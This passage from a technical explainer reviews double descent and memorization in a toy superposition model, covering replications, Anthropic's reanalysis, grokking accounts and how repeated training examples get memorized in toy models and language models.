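A model can also get a lower test loss than one that always outputs zero, even if it ignores its input. If all its weights are zero and each bias equals the average value of the corresponding feature, its test loss is about 0.99925, by a simple calculation. This is 0.00075 below the loss of 1 from always outputting zero, which is a larger gain than from recovering five features perfectly. A model that did both would reach about 0.9987. A test loss just below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any features.

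Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, made this comparison directly. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 features at S = 0.99, which keeps the average at ten active features per example. They trained models with two hidden dimensions on 22 dataset sizes, with five random starts at each size, and compared them with a constant output equal to the average training example. These are some of their results:

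| Examples T | Training loss | Test loss | Test loss of the constant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000 | 1.103 | 1.318 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.999 | 1.195 |
| 30 | 0.689 | 1.010 | 1.026 |
| 100 | 0.880 | 1.032 | 1.002 |
| 200 | 0.932 | 1.248 | 0.997 |
| 500 | 0.961 | 1.534 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.975 | 1.058 | 0.994 |
| 1,946 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| 40,000 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.992 |

The test loss peaks at 1.53 with 500 examples and settles at about 0.993 with larger training sets. But the constant output does better than the network on the same test inputs at every size from 100 examples up. Sun and colleagues conclude that the final drop in loss doesn't establish that the network learned shared features.

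Their networks also performed worse than the design allows. A model that recovered five of the 1,000 features and returned the average for the rest would have a loss of about 0.988. The shorter training, 3,000 steps instead of 50,000, may be the reason. The evidence that the original models learned features is the pentagon in the plots, not the test loss.

### How the loss can exceed 1

For an input x of unit length and an output x', the loss is

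‖x − x'‖² = 1 − 2x·x' + ‖x'‖²

Neither x nor x' has negative values, so any overlap between them lowers the loss. The loss rises above 1 only when the model outputs too much in the wrong places. An output of length L that doesn't overlap with the input gives a loss of 1 + L². A test loss of 1.01 could therefore come from outputs of length 0.1 on every input, or from outputs of length 1 on one input in a hundred.

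Sun and colleagues measured the average overlap between output and input, and the formula then gives the average squared length of the output. Models trained on five examples output almost nothing on new inputs. With 500 examples, the squared length was about 0.60 but the overlap was only 0.03, so the output was large and nearly all of it was wrong. With 40,000 examples, the squared length fell back to about 0.006.

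Their measurements also separate the effect of the weights from that of the biases. With 500 examples, the active outputs would have had an average squared length of about 5.7 without the biases. The biases cancelled about 5.1 of this, leaving about 0.6, a small difference between two large quantities.

This suggests how the storage scheme from the previous section breaks down. The scheme produces no output for new inputs only because they barely overlap with the stored examples. In this version of the data, two random examples share a feature about 10% of the time, so a new input overlaps with roughly 50 of 500 training examples. Training fits the biases to the training examples, so they can leave large errors when a new input produces a different combination of overlaps. This explanation fits the measurements, but nobody has traced the errors in individual inputs to confirm it.

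The loss of 1.10 with three examples comes instead from positive biases. Three points spaced around a circle are so far apart that the model can store the examples exactly with positive biases, but a positive bias makes a feature appear in the output for almost any input. In the measurements, the biases account for nearly all of the output with three examples.

### The effect of model size, weight decay and training time

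Henighan and colleagues also varied T and m together, to check whether the bump at m = 2 was due to the very small hidden space or the difficulty of training one. They again trained four models for each combination and mapped the average test loss. The map has regions where adding data raises the loss and regions where adding hidden dimensions raises it. Training gave much more consistent results when m was above 3, so the bump isn't confined to models that are hard to train.

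Adding hidden dimensions can raise the test loss for the same reason that removing data can. At a fixed dataset size, a larger hidden space has more room for individual examples, so the model can shift from storing features back towards memorization, passing through the range where the test loss is high.

The other tests used m = 4. Reducing the weight decay from its usual value of 0.01 made the bump larger, and raising it to 1.0 removed the bump. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At 0.01, a weight that nothing else changes loses only about 22% of its value over the whole training run. At 1.0, such a weight shrinks almost to zero, and no weight can grow much beyond 1, because at that size the shrinkage cancels the largest step AdamW normally takes. The result fits an explanation in which the bump depends on large weights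 and biases that nearly cancel. It also fits Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument that regularization suppresses double descent.

At m = 4, training for longer also made the bump in test loss larger. Anthropic later found that failed optimization caused much of the confusion in the middle regime. But if the models did badly on new inputs only because training had stopped too early, more training should have shrunk the bump.

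### What the replications found

Jermyn's replication, which Henighan and colleagues published with their paper, found the same three regimes but with different boundaries. His models left the memorizing regime at about 100 examples instead of 700, and reached the generalizing regime at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Test loss between those points reached as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. An output orthogonal to the input would need a length of about 70 to produce a loss that high.

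Jermyn repeated his runs and got the same differences. As far as he could tell, he had trained his models exactly as the paper described, and he suspected that the differences had a common cause. Henighan and colleagues replied that some training setting must differ, but they couldn't identify it. They weren't very concerned, because they cared about whether the transition exists, not where it falls in a toy problem.

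Part of the gap may come from the biases, which were larger in Jermyn's models than in the original ones, because an error in cancelling large quantities can be large. But a threefold difference in the largest bias norms seems too small to explain the whole gap.

Three versions of the experiment, including the runs by Sun and colleagues, have produced peaks of 0.01, 0.53 and about 5,000 above the baseline. The peak appeared in all three, but its height depends on details that nobody has identified. The original value of 1.01 is therefore weak evidence of how badly a network in the middle regime must perform.

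Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, replicated most of Henighan and colleagues' results and tried several other networks. He first reduced the number of features to 1,000 and S to 0.99. The peak in test loss remained, with similar arrangements of examples and features on either side, but it came at dataset sizes about ten times smaller. Because he changed both settings at once, this test doesn't show which one moved the peak.

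Hobbhahn then put a ReLU between the two layers and gave each layer its own weights and biases, making the network a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). MLPs make up a large part of most language models. The test loss again had a peak. With two hidden dimensions, the examples formed a horseshoe instead of a full circle near the transition. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the biases shifted most of the circle into the region where both values are positive. Hobbhahn also measured how often the largest output belonged to the same feature as the largest input. After the transition, this accuracy was better than chance on new inputs, which is clearer evidence of generalization than a loss slightly below 1.

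His third network modeled the unembedding, the last layer of a language model, which turns a hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. It had no ReLU, and Hobbhahn trained it to identify the largest feature in the input. He used cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which penalizes a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The test loss peaked again, and the test accuracy was roughly its mirror image. One of these models, trained on 500 examples, classified every training input correctly but none of the new ones.

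Hobbhahn tentatively concluded that double descent is fairly regular and likely to appear in many settings. His results show that the peak doesn't depend on the squared-error loss, a final ReLU or using the same weights for both layers. But all his networks were tiny and learned from the same kind of artificial sparse data.

### Why there is a peak without noise

In many demonstrations of double descent, the peak comes from noise in the training data, such as wrong labels. The toy model is trained to reproduce its input, so its targets are never wrong. Henighan and colleagues attribute its peak to compression into two dimensions, which makes some error unavoidable and has the same effect as noise.

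A model that represents five features leaves more than 99% of each training example unexplained. Training can still lower the loss by adjusting the weights to fit part of this remainder in particular examples. But the other features occur almost independently of the five, so any pattern in the training set that links the two groups is mostly a coincidence. Fitting such a pattern, like fitting a wrong label, lowers the loss on the training examples but not on new inputs.

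Sun and colleagues suggest a rough explanation for the rise and fall in test loss. With few examples, a network can fit individual patterns without responding much to most new inputs. As the examples become harder to fit all at once, the network may need stronger responses, which also act on new inputs. With still more data, such fits are no longer worthwhile, and the responses shrink again.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a precedent in linear regression, where a regular pattern the model can't capture is enough to cause a peak in test loss. Nakkiran points out that when the model is linear but the true rule is not, more data can also worsen the average prediction, as well as increase the scatter around it.

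Randomness inside a network can also raise test loss. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) studies networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, and distinguishes two peaks that can occur as the dataset grows. One appears when the number of examples equals the number of inputs, and comes only from noise in the labels. The other appears when the number of examples equals the number of parameters, and comes partly from the random choice of the first layer. Test loss can therefore peak without label noise in networks other than the toy model, although the toy model's first layer is trained.

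### How far the comparison with linear regression goes

In both the toy model and linear regression, test loss rises and then falls as data are added, and penalizing large weights lowers the peak. They differ mainly in how well the model fits its training data at the peak.

In linear regression, test loss peaks where the model can only just fit its training set, and Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true of deep networks. In the runs by Sun and colleagues, the network already failed to fit five examples exactly, with a training loss of 0.04. Test loss peaked at 500 examples, about a hundred times later than this would predict. By then the training loss was 0.96 and the network reconstructed almost nothing.

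Sun and colleagues looked for a connection through sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. They calculated the derivative of every output with respect to every input, combined the derivatives over the test inputs into one table and took the overall size of that table. For linear regression with noise, they show that on average

test error = missed signal + V

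sensitivity = recovered signal + V

where V = σ² Σⱼ 1/sⱼ². Here σ² is the variance of the noise and sⱼ measures how much the training inputs vary in direction j. If they barely vary in some direction, sⱼ is small and V is large, so error and sensitivity peak together.

In a simulation with 128 weights and noise of standard deviation 0.3, the median test error was 0.54 with 96 examples, 19.9 with 128 and 0.36 with 160. Without noise, the error fell from 0.26 with 96 examples to zero with 128, and there was no peak.

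The toy model's sensitivity followed its test loss closely, with a correlation of 0.98 over all 22 training set sizes. The sensitivity rose from 0.5 with five examples to 670 with 500, then fell to about 2. It was above 10 at only four sizes, so the correlation depends mainly on the points around the peak. The match is also not very surprising, since a network whose output on new inputs is large and wrong will usually be sensitive to its input. Sun and colleagues say that the regression shows how a shared peak can arise but doesn't identify a source of noise in the toy task.

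Averaging the predictions of models trained on different training sets could further test the analogy with linear regression. In linear regression, the amplified noise differs between training sets, so averaging reduces the peak, much as it did in the experiments by Cheng and Spiegel. In the toy model, the wrong outputs at the peak have an average squared length of about 0.6. If these outputs are unrelated across models, averaging ten models would cut this to about 0.06 and remove almost all of the rise. If the peak remained, the models would be making the same mistakes, and the explanation from linear regression would not apply.

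### Peaks in other autoencoders and denoising networks

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, usually through a narrow layer called a bottleneck. Earlier work had argued that autoencoders trained without labels don't show double descent. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) proved that a linear autoencoder's test loss never rises as the bottleneck widens, and that the sizes of the other layers make no difference. But in nonlinear autoencoders, they found peaks in the test loss when they increased the model size, the training time or the number of examples.

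The theorem doesn't cover the toy model's peak, even with the ReLU removed. It concerns model size and assumes enough examples to span every input dimension. With 10,000 features, that takes at least 10,000 examples, beyond the middle regime of the original experiment.

Noise mattered much more in these autoencoders than in the toy model. Rahimi and colleagues trained on noisy data and tested on clean data. Test loss peaked most clearly when most training examples contained noise about 30 times as powerful as the signal. The peak vanished when only 20% of the examples were noisy, or when noise and signal were equally strong.

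The difference probably comes from how much the bottleneck can preserve. In their synthetic data, the clean inputs vary in a limited number of directions, so a wide enough bottleneck can preserve all of the signal, and added noise has to supply the part that the network can't learn. The toy data need no added noise because the unrepresented features outweigh the five represented ones by about 2,000 to 1.

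Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, also show a peak in test loss that involves memorization. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces, pairing each photograph with k fixed patterns of noise. In a simplified model that they solved mathematically, the test loss starts to rise when the number of parameters is comparable to T, the number of photographs, and peaks at a much larger number, comparable to T × k.

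Beyond the peak, the test loss falls again but levels off above its earlier minimum. The larger networks find smoother solutions, as in ordinary double descent, but these bring them closer to reproducing the training photographs, not the true distribution of faces. Similarly, the toy model's loss on the memorizing side of the peak returns only to about 1, the score for outputting nothing. Urfin and colleagues removed both the peak and the high plateau with suitable regularization or early stopping, and the large networks then did better than unregularized networks of any size.

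## What decides when the model switches from examples to features

In the original experiment, the trained models began to represent features at about 5,000 examples. Jermyn asked Henighan and colleagues what determines this number, and they suggested two explanations. The model might no longer be able to store the examples at that point, for instance because weight decay keeps the weights too small for a larger polygon of examples. Or the features might by then have recurred often enough for the model to distinguish them. If a feature occurs in only one example, nothing in the data separates it from the nine or so others in that example. The model can pick it out after it has occurred several times in different combinations.

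### About ten appearances per feature

Jermyn tested both explanations on models with two hidden dimensions. He tracked the largest dimensionality of any feature, which jumps when a model starts to represent features. If weight decay made the storage of examples fail, stronger weight decay should move the jump to smaller datasets. The jump stayed at the same dataset size for every weight decay rate he tried.

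If features have to recur, the jump should depend on sparsity instead. A feature appears in about T(1 − S) of the T training examples, so a fixed number of appearances corresponds to a dataset size proportional to 1/(1 − S). Jermyn trained models at very different sparsities and found that they all switched when each feature had appeared roughly ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples at S = 0.999 and about 1,000 at S = 0.99.

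The number ten is approximate. The original models switched at five appearances per feature, and the models in Jermyn's replication switched at twenty. The difference probably isn't due to chance, since Hobbhahn reports in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* that models trained with different random seeds switched at the same point.

Storage can also fail for reasons other than weight decay. Examples that share features are hard to store exactly however large the weights are, and each example overlaps with about Tn(1 − S)² others. If these overlaps determine when the model switches, making features ten times as common with n fixed would make the switch happen with a hundredth as many examples, whereas the recurrence explanation predicts a tenth as many. Jermyn's result is therefore also evidence against the overlap explanation, provided that he kept n fixed. Hobbhahn's results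 don't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the tenfold shift he found when he changed n and S together.

Jermyn doubted that recurrence fully explained the switch. In models with more hidden dimensions, the curves for different sparsities didn't line up as closely. The largest feature dimensionality also fell as datasets grew beyond the switch, which he found puzzling.

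### The solution with the lowest training loss

These tests show when trained models switched, but not whether training had found the best solution. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan examined this question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). The unexplained middle regime had worried them because it looked like a possible counterexample to their team's understanding of neural networks in terms of feature directions in superposition.

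They trained models at many different learning rates and compared the training losses. A memorizing solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and a generalizing solution had the lowest loss beyond that. If L_mem and L_gen are the training losses of the two solutions, the lowest loss at each dataset size is

L_min(T) = min(L_mem(T), L_gen(T))

The two losses are equal at the crossover, so L_min doesn't jump there, but its slope and the best arrangement of the weights change abruptly. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition.

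Jermyn, Olah and Henighan concluded that the original middle regime was an artifact of failed optimization. They attributed the failures to the small hidden space and don't expect them to be nearly as common in more realistic models. They also concluded that features in superposition fully explain the toy model after all.

The update is preliminary. It is meant to be read like a few minutes of a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting, and it describes the experiment in only two paragraphs. But a simple calculation supports part of the claim. Recovering five features perfectly lowers the training loss by about 0.0005. Storing one example perfectly, while returning nothing for the examples that aren't stored, lowers it by 1/T, where T is the number of training examples. With 10,000 training examples, storing five of them lowers the loss as much as recovering the five features. The storage scheme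 described earlier can hold 30 orthogonal examples using weights that ordinary training could plausibly reach, which would lower the loss by 0.003, six times as much as the features do.

With 500,000 examples, a model would have to store 250 of them to match the five features, and whether it can depends on how well training works. If training found a better memorizing solution than those in the update, the crossover would move to an even larger dataset, so 500,000 is an estimate.

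The dataset sizes compare as follows, for n = 10,000 and S = 0.999:

| Change | Examples T | Appearances per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models leave the memorizing regime | 100 to 700 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| The best solution begins to store clusters of examples | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Trained models begin to represent features | 5,000 to 20,000 | 5 to 20 |
| Features give the lowest training loss | about 500,000 | 500 |

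The trained models switched to features at datasets 25 to 100 times smaller than the size at which features gave the lowest training loss. Jermyn's ten appearances therefore seem to be the number needed for training to find a feature, not the number at which features become the best way to fit the training data.

Jermyn had already seen a sign of this in the original work, where some models trained on 10,000 examples briefly learned generalizing features and then forgot them by the end of training. If memorizing has the lower training loss at that size, forgetting the features could have improved the fit to the training data, even though it hurt generalization.

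### Clusters of examples

Between about 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the best solution gradually changes from storing single examples to storing clusters of correlated ones. Anthropic's explanation is that overlaps between examples prevent exact storage in larger datasets, so the model groups examples by the features they share. These overlaps build up gradually, so the update's starting point of about 1,000 examples can't be a sharp threshold. The points also form a finer pattern, which the update calls "triangles" but doesn't explain.

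A cluster is partway between an example and a feature. Suppose k examples each have ten active features and share exactly one of them. In the average of these examples, the shared feature accounts for about 10% of the squared length when k = 1, 46% when k = 10 and 89% when k = 100. A direction for a large cluster of this kind is therefore almost the same as a direction for the feature, and it would respond to new inputs that contain the feature.

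But the change at 500,000 examples is abrupt, so the clusters in the best solution probably don't just grow until they become features. By then each feature has appeared in about 500 examples, and their average would be nearly identical to the feature. The memorizing solution presumably uses smaller clusters, and more than five of them.

Diffusion models may have a similar intermediate stage. In experiments on two sets of photographs, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found that "spurious patterns" appeared and then disappeared around the change from memorization to generalization. The term comes from the theory of associative memory, where it means stable patterns that match no stored example and are often blends of several. The patterns appeared at every model size tested, although larger models changed over at larger dataset sizes. They resemble the toy model's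 clusters, but nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

### What remains of the link with double descent

Henighan and colleagues concluded that their models show double descent as they go from representing examples to representing features. This still accurately describes the trained models with two hidden dimensions, whose test loss peaked between the two regimes. But in the reanalysis, the solution with the lowest training loss was still a memorizing one at the dataset sizes where test loss peaked, so the peak can't mark the point where features become the better fit. It occurs where training no longer found good memorizing solutions and did not yet reliably find features.

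Better-trained models might have a peak near 500,000 examples, somewhere else, or nowhere. The reanalysis compared training losses, so it doesn't answer this.

Test loss peaks at m = 4 and in other larger hidden spaces, where training was much more consistent. This suggests that double descent isn't only a product of failed optimization. But even consistent runs could all have missed the best solution in the same way. Repeating the comparison of learning rates at m = 4 would show which solution has the lowest training loss around the peak. Until then, the evidence supports a peak in test loss between two kinds of trained model, but not the claim that a change in the best representation causes it.

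Schaeffer and colleagues object to the distinction between data-point features and generalizing features. In linear regression with more weights than examples, one can write the solution in terms of how similar the training examples are to each other. With more examples than weights, one writes it in terms of how the inputs vary together. Both descriptions contain the same numbers, which measure how much the data vary in each direction, and the test loss can peak when one of these numbers gets very small. The more convenient description changes at the peak, but this change doesn't cause it. They add that data-point features "can and very often do generalize".

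A model that uses data-point features doesn't always overfit. A linear regression, for example, can generalize by combining what it learned from every training example that a new input partly resembles. The toy model's biases and ReLU remove such partial matches, so when it has few training examples, its data-point features don't generalize.

### Why training might choose features early

A Bayesian analysis gives one reason why the solution with the lowest loss need not win. Instead of training one model, a Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on the data. Chen and colleagues used this approach to compare polygons of features in the toy model. Apart from smaller terms, the learner favours the type of solution with the lowest value of

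T · L + λ log T

where L is the solution's loss, suitably scaled, and λ measures its complexity. With six features and two hidden dimensions, a pentagon has a squared error of 0.069 and a λ of 7, while a hexagon has an error of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon is more complex because it has to fix three more numbers, namely two weights and a bias. The pentagon can therefore win on small datasets, but the hexagon wins on large ones because its lower error counts once per example.

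A solution that stores many examples has to fix the weights of every feature they contain, while a pentagon of features fixes the weights of only five. By this measure, a Bayesian learner could favour features even when memorizing gives a lower training loss. But Chen and colleagues didn't analyse stored examples, and ordinary training isn't Bayesian. They did find that ordinary training tended to move from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. This may also have happened in the models that learned features and then forgot them.

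Research on grokking offers another explanation, in which two mechanisms compete inside the network. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly long before it learns to handle new inputs. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a memorizing circuit forms quickly and a generalizing circuit forms slowly. The generalizing circuit needs smaller weights to fit the same data, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general rule needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits need equally large weights to fit the data, and grokking is likely only above that size.

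In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended this account to models of different sizes. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Larger models could memorize more examples but needed fewer to generalize. A model with a hidden size of 64 got almost every new sum right after training on 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000.

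These two trends can produce double descent as the model grows. With 2,600 training examples, very small models couldn't memorize them all and partly learned the rule. Models with hidden sizes between 24 and 40 could memorize all the examples, but got no new sums right. Larger models began to generalize again. This dip in accuracy on new sums was smaller with 3,000 examples and disappeared with 4,000 or 5,000. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would make the dip more pronounced, and it did when they used 3,000 examples and squared the sum before taking the remainder.

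Efficiency is less likely to explain the switch in the toy model than in the addition task. In the addition task, both circuits can fit the training data perfectly, so when they need equally large weights, stronger weight decay penalizes them equally. The critical dataset size therefore need not depend on weight decay. In the toy model, storing many examples fits the training data better than a pentagon of features but takes larger weights. Stronger weight decay should therefore favour features and make the switch happen at a smaller dataset size, but Jermyn found that it didn't.

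Speed of learning fits the toy model better. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested the role of speed in small transformers that learned modular division. Modulo 7, for example, 6 divided by 4 is 5, because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. They measured how long each model took to generalize, and how long a model of the same size took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information. Many models had enough capacity to memorize the training data but generalized without memorizing it first. For these models, generalizing was faster than memorizing.

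Grokking began close to the model size at which memorizing became as fast as generalizing. Across ten versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the predictions were typically about 48% too high. The time needed to memorize rose steeply with the amount of data. According to a fitted formula, memorizing took about 37 passes through the data when the data filled a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they filled half.

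Something similar could happen in the toy model. Storing thousands of overlapping examples may take much longer than finding five features that each recur ten times, so the model would learn the features first. The models that later lost their features would show the reverse of grokking, generalizing first and memorizing afterwards. However, Song and Ye studied only arithmetic tasks, and their predictions need recalibrating for each training setup. Their measure of generalization time also includes any time spent memorizing along the way.

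Experiments on diffusion models give some support to the opposite view, that training loss decides when the switch happens. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, proposed that a trained model memorizes exactly when a memorizing solution of its size has a lower training loss than the true distribution of the data. They generated data from a few clusters and trained models with different numbers of adjustable components. They counted an output as memorized if it was at least three times closer to one training example than to any other. As the theory had predicted, the switch came at a roughly fixed ratio of components to training examples. Models began producing mostly memorized outputs when they had about four components for every five examples.

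To predict the ratio itself, Buchanan and colleagues had to choose how much weight to give the loss at each noise level. They fitted these weights to the switches they had observed, and the weights then accurately predicted the switch in held-out cases. This shows a regular pattern, but it's weaker evidence than a prediction from the loss the models were trained on. In the toy model, the proposed rule is off by a factor of 25 to 100 in dataset size, perhaps because good memorizing solutions are so hard to find with two hidden dimensions.

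Training time may matter more for larger diffusion models. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports difficulty finding a setup, even with a fairly small image set, in which a model first produced reasonable images and later memorized its training data within a practical training time. Earlier theory predicts that the time needed to memorize grows in proportion to dataset size. The paper therefore conjectures that most practical models generalize because training stops long before they could memorize.

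If speed also explains the toy model's switch, longer training should move the switch to larger datasets, towards the crossover at 500,000 examples. Henighan and colleagues varied the training time at m = 4, but reported its effect on test loss, not on the dataset size at which features appeared.

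## Repeated examples, and a test for finding stored ones

The experiments so far used datasets in which every example appears once. In real datasets, a popular speech or software licence can appear many times, even when the corpus is far too large to memorize as a whole. Henighan and colleagues suggested that Jermyn test the toy model on a large dataset in which a few examples repeat. The models he trained stored the repeated examples and represented features at the same time.

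### Repeated examples in a large dataset

In Jermyn's clearest case, the dataset had 30,000 examples, enough for a model with two hidden dimensions to learn its usual pentagon of features. One example appeared five times. The trained model still had a pentagon, but one of its five corners represented the repeated example instead of a feature.

Repeating an example only two or three times made no visible difference. When several examples were repeated often enough, each replaced one feature. With more than five such examples, the model stored five of them and represented none of the features it would otherwise have learned.

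The limit of five is odd, because the problems that limit two neurons to about five features don't apply to stored examples. Ten repeated examples would fit on a ten-sided polygon with r² of about 5.2, which ordinary training can easily reach. Storing all ten would reduce training loss by twice as much as storing five. Anthropic's 2023 reanalysis found that training had missed a better solution for datasets without repeats, and the same may have happened here, but Jermyn didn't test this.

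### How many repeats are enough

Jermyn estimated the threshold by comparing how much loss the model saves in each case. A feature appears in about T(1 − S) examples. If its typical strength is A, learning it perfectly saves roughly AT(1 − S) over the whole dataset. An example has about n(1 − S) active features, so storing an example that appears R times saves roughly RnA(1 − S). Storing the example is worth more when

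R > T/n

up to a constant factor. The strength and the sparsity cancel.

The constant is 1, which follows from the squared errors calculated earlier. Storing an example perfectly reduces the squared error by 1 for each copy, or R in total, and learning a feature perfectly reduces it by 1/n per example, or T/n in total. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, learning a feature reduces the error by 3. Storing an example that appears five times reduces it by 5, so that example should replace a feature, while storing one that appears twice reduces it by only 2. This agrees with what Jermyn saw, provided that his runs with two or three repeats used a dataset of the same size.

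He then trained many models with a single repeated example and varied both R and T. As a rough sign of memorization, he checked whether the repeated example was among the top 0.1% of examples by dimensionality. The results were noisy, which he thought might reflect the difficulty of training with two hidden dimensions. At larger values of T/n, the boundary between memorized and unmemorized examples followed the line

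R = 0.4 T/n

A constant of 0.4 means the models stored examples that reduced the loss less than half as much as a perfectly learned feature would. An ideal pentagon recovers about 95% of the squared strength of a feature that is active alone, so imperfect recovery needn't lower the constant by much. But the trained models may have been well short of ideal, and the 0.1% test may count examples that a model has only partly stored.

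At low values of T/n, the models needed more than T/n repeats. The fitted line can't hold there anyway. With n = 10,000, it falls below one appearance at T = 25,000, which would make every example in smaller datasets worth storing. This may well be true for training loss, since the reanalysis found that a memorizing solution had the lowest loss up to about 500,000 examples. Jermyn's argument, which compares one example with one feature for a single corner of the pentagon, describes what training did in large datasets rather than the best possible use of the hidden space.

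The experiment also doesn't test the calculation's result that the threshold is independent of sparsity. Jermyn used two settings, one with 10,000 features at S = 0.999 and one with 1,000 features at S = 0.99. Both give ten active features per example, so 1/n and 1 − S change together. The line R = 0.4T/n is then the same as R = 0.04T(1 − S), and we can't tell from the data whether the threshold depends on the number of features or on how often each one appears.

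Models close to the threshold had what Jermyn called "near misses", in which they stored the repeated example partway through training and later lost it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition in networks that learn many linear regression tasks through a limited number of shared dimensions. It proves that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, meaning frequency times strength. A network may start to learn a rare feature, but if the weakest common feature has a higher utility, it eventually replaces the rare one. In the toy model, a repeated example has a utility of R/T and a feature has a utility of 1/n, which gives Jermyn's threshold again.

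In their simulations, narrow networks also forgot a rare task during the gaps between its appearances. This forgetting is unlikely to explain the near misses. If Jermyn trained on full batches, as in the main experiment, the repeated example was present at every step.

### Repeated text in language models

Under Jermyn's rule, the number of copies matters only relative to the size of the dataset. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size by training language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, benchmark questions and other texts into some of the training sets, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The random assignment matters because text that people copy often may also be easy to predict, and the effects of copying and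 predictability are hard to separate in ordinary training data.

For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every task when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion. Jermyn's rule predicts both the direction and the size of this effect, since a corpus five times larger should require five times as many copies. Wei and colleagues report that memorization rises more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus, but they don't estimate how far the curve shifts.

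Forgetting could produce the same result. A language model reads its corpus in order, so copies in a larger corpus are farther apart. Wei and colleagues also included the inserted texts in only part of the training of 1-billion-parameter models. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. The toy model trains on all its examples at once, so order doesn't affect its threshold. Placing the same copies in the last 25 billion tokens of both corpora would help separate the two explanations, because the gaps between copies would be equal.

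Model size is another difference. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts at fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model, but Jermyn's threshold depends on n, the number of features in the data, and not on m, the number of hidden dimensions. All features in the toy data are equally valuable, so adding a dimension lets the model represent more of them, but a repeated example still has to compete with a feature worth T/n. In language, some features are far more common than others. A larger model has room for rarer ones, so the weakest feature it represents is worth less and a repeated text can displace it more easily. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues predict this for their regression tasks. They also inserted new tasks into the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

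The change in the Hubble models is also gradual. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from obscure books into the training data of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They then tried to tell these passages apart from similar ones they had left out, using only the model's loss on each. The chance that a randomly chosen inserted passage had a lower loss than one left out, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 for one copy, 0.56 for four, 0.73 for sixteen and 0.996 for sixty-four. This smooth average is compatible with a sharp threshold for each passage, if some passages are easier to memorize than others.

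Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, did find a sharp threshold when the texts to be learned were all of the same kind. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% or less of the training data, but its recall began to improve steadily above 30%. At 20%, training sixteen times as long didn't help, although the model had by then seen each biography about 3,000 times.

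Their explanation is close to Jermyn's. A model with limited capacity does best by using each bit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. Below the threshold, another bit lowers the loss more if it stores web text than if it stores biographies. This suggests removing some of the biographies at random while keeping their total share fixed, so that each remaining biography appears more often. When Gu and colleagues did this, the models memorized significantly more biographies in total.

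The two studies together show that no single relative frequency works as a threshold for all models. In the failed runs at a 20% share, each biography made up about six ten-millionths of the training tokens. The texts in Hubble average about 100 tokens, so sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens make up roughly a fortieth of that fraction. Yet at sixteen copies, an attacker who already knew most of an inserted biography could get the 8-billion-parameter model to supply missing details with nearly 100% accuracy. The comparison is only rough, because that model is more than a hundred times larger than the one Gu and colleagues used, and the tests differ too.

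The number of repeats needed also changes during training. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of them far more common than others. Rarer sequences took longer to memorize but needed fewer presentations. Over the range where the pattern held, a sequence 100 times rarer needed about 1/25 as many presentations in their 12-layer models. The models had apparently become faster at memorizing with practice. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training, the models memorized the new set faster than the first, and their largest one-layer model memorized some sequences after a single presentation. The sequences were random, so the models can't have become faster by learning structure in the data. Jermyn's balance of losses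 doesn't include this effect.

Repeated examples can also make a model worse on other text. Wei and colleagues saw no general decline, but their insertions made up less than 0.1% of the training data. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens, and only the number of repeats varied. Loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, a run without repeats would have reached the same loss as the worst setting with about two-thirds of the computation.

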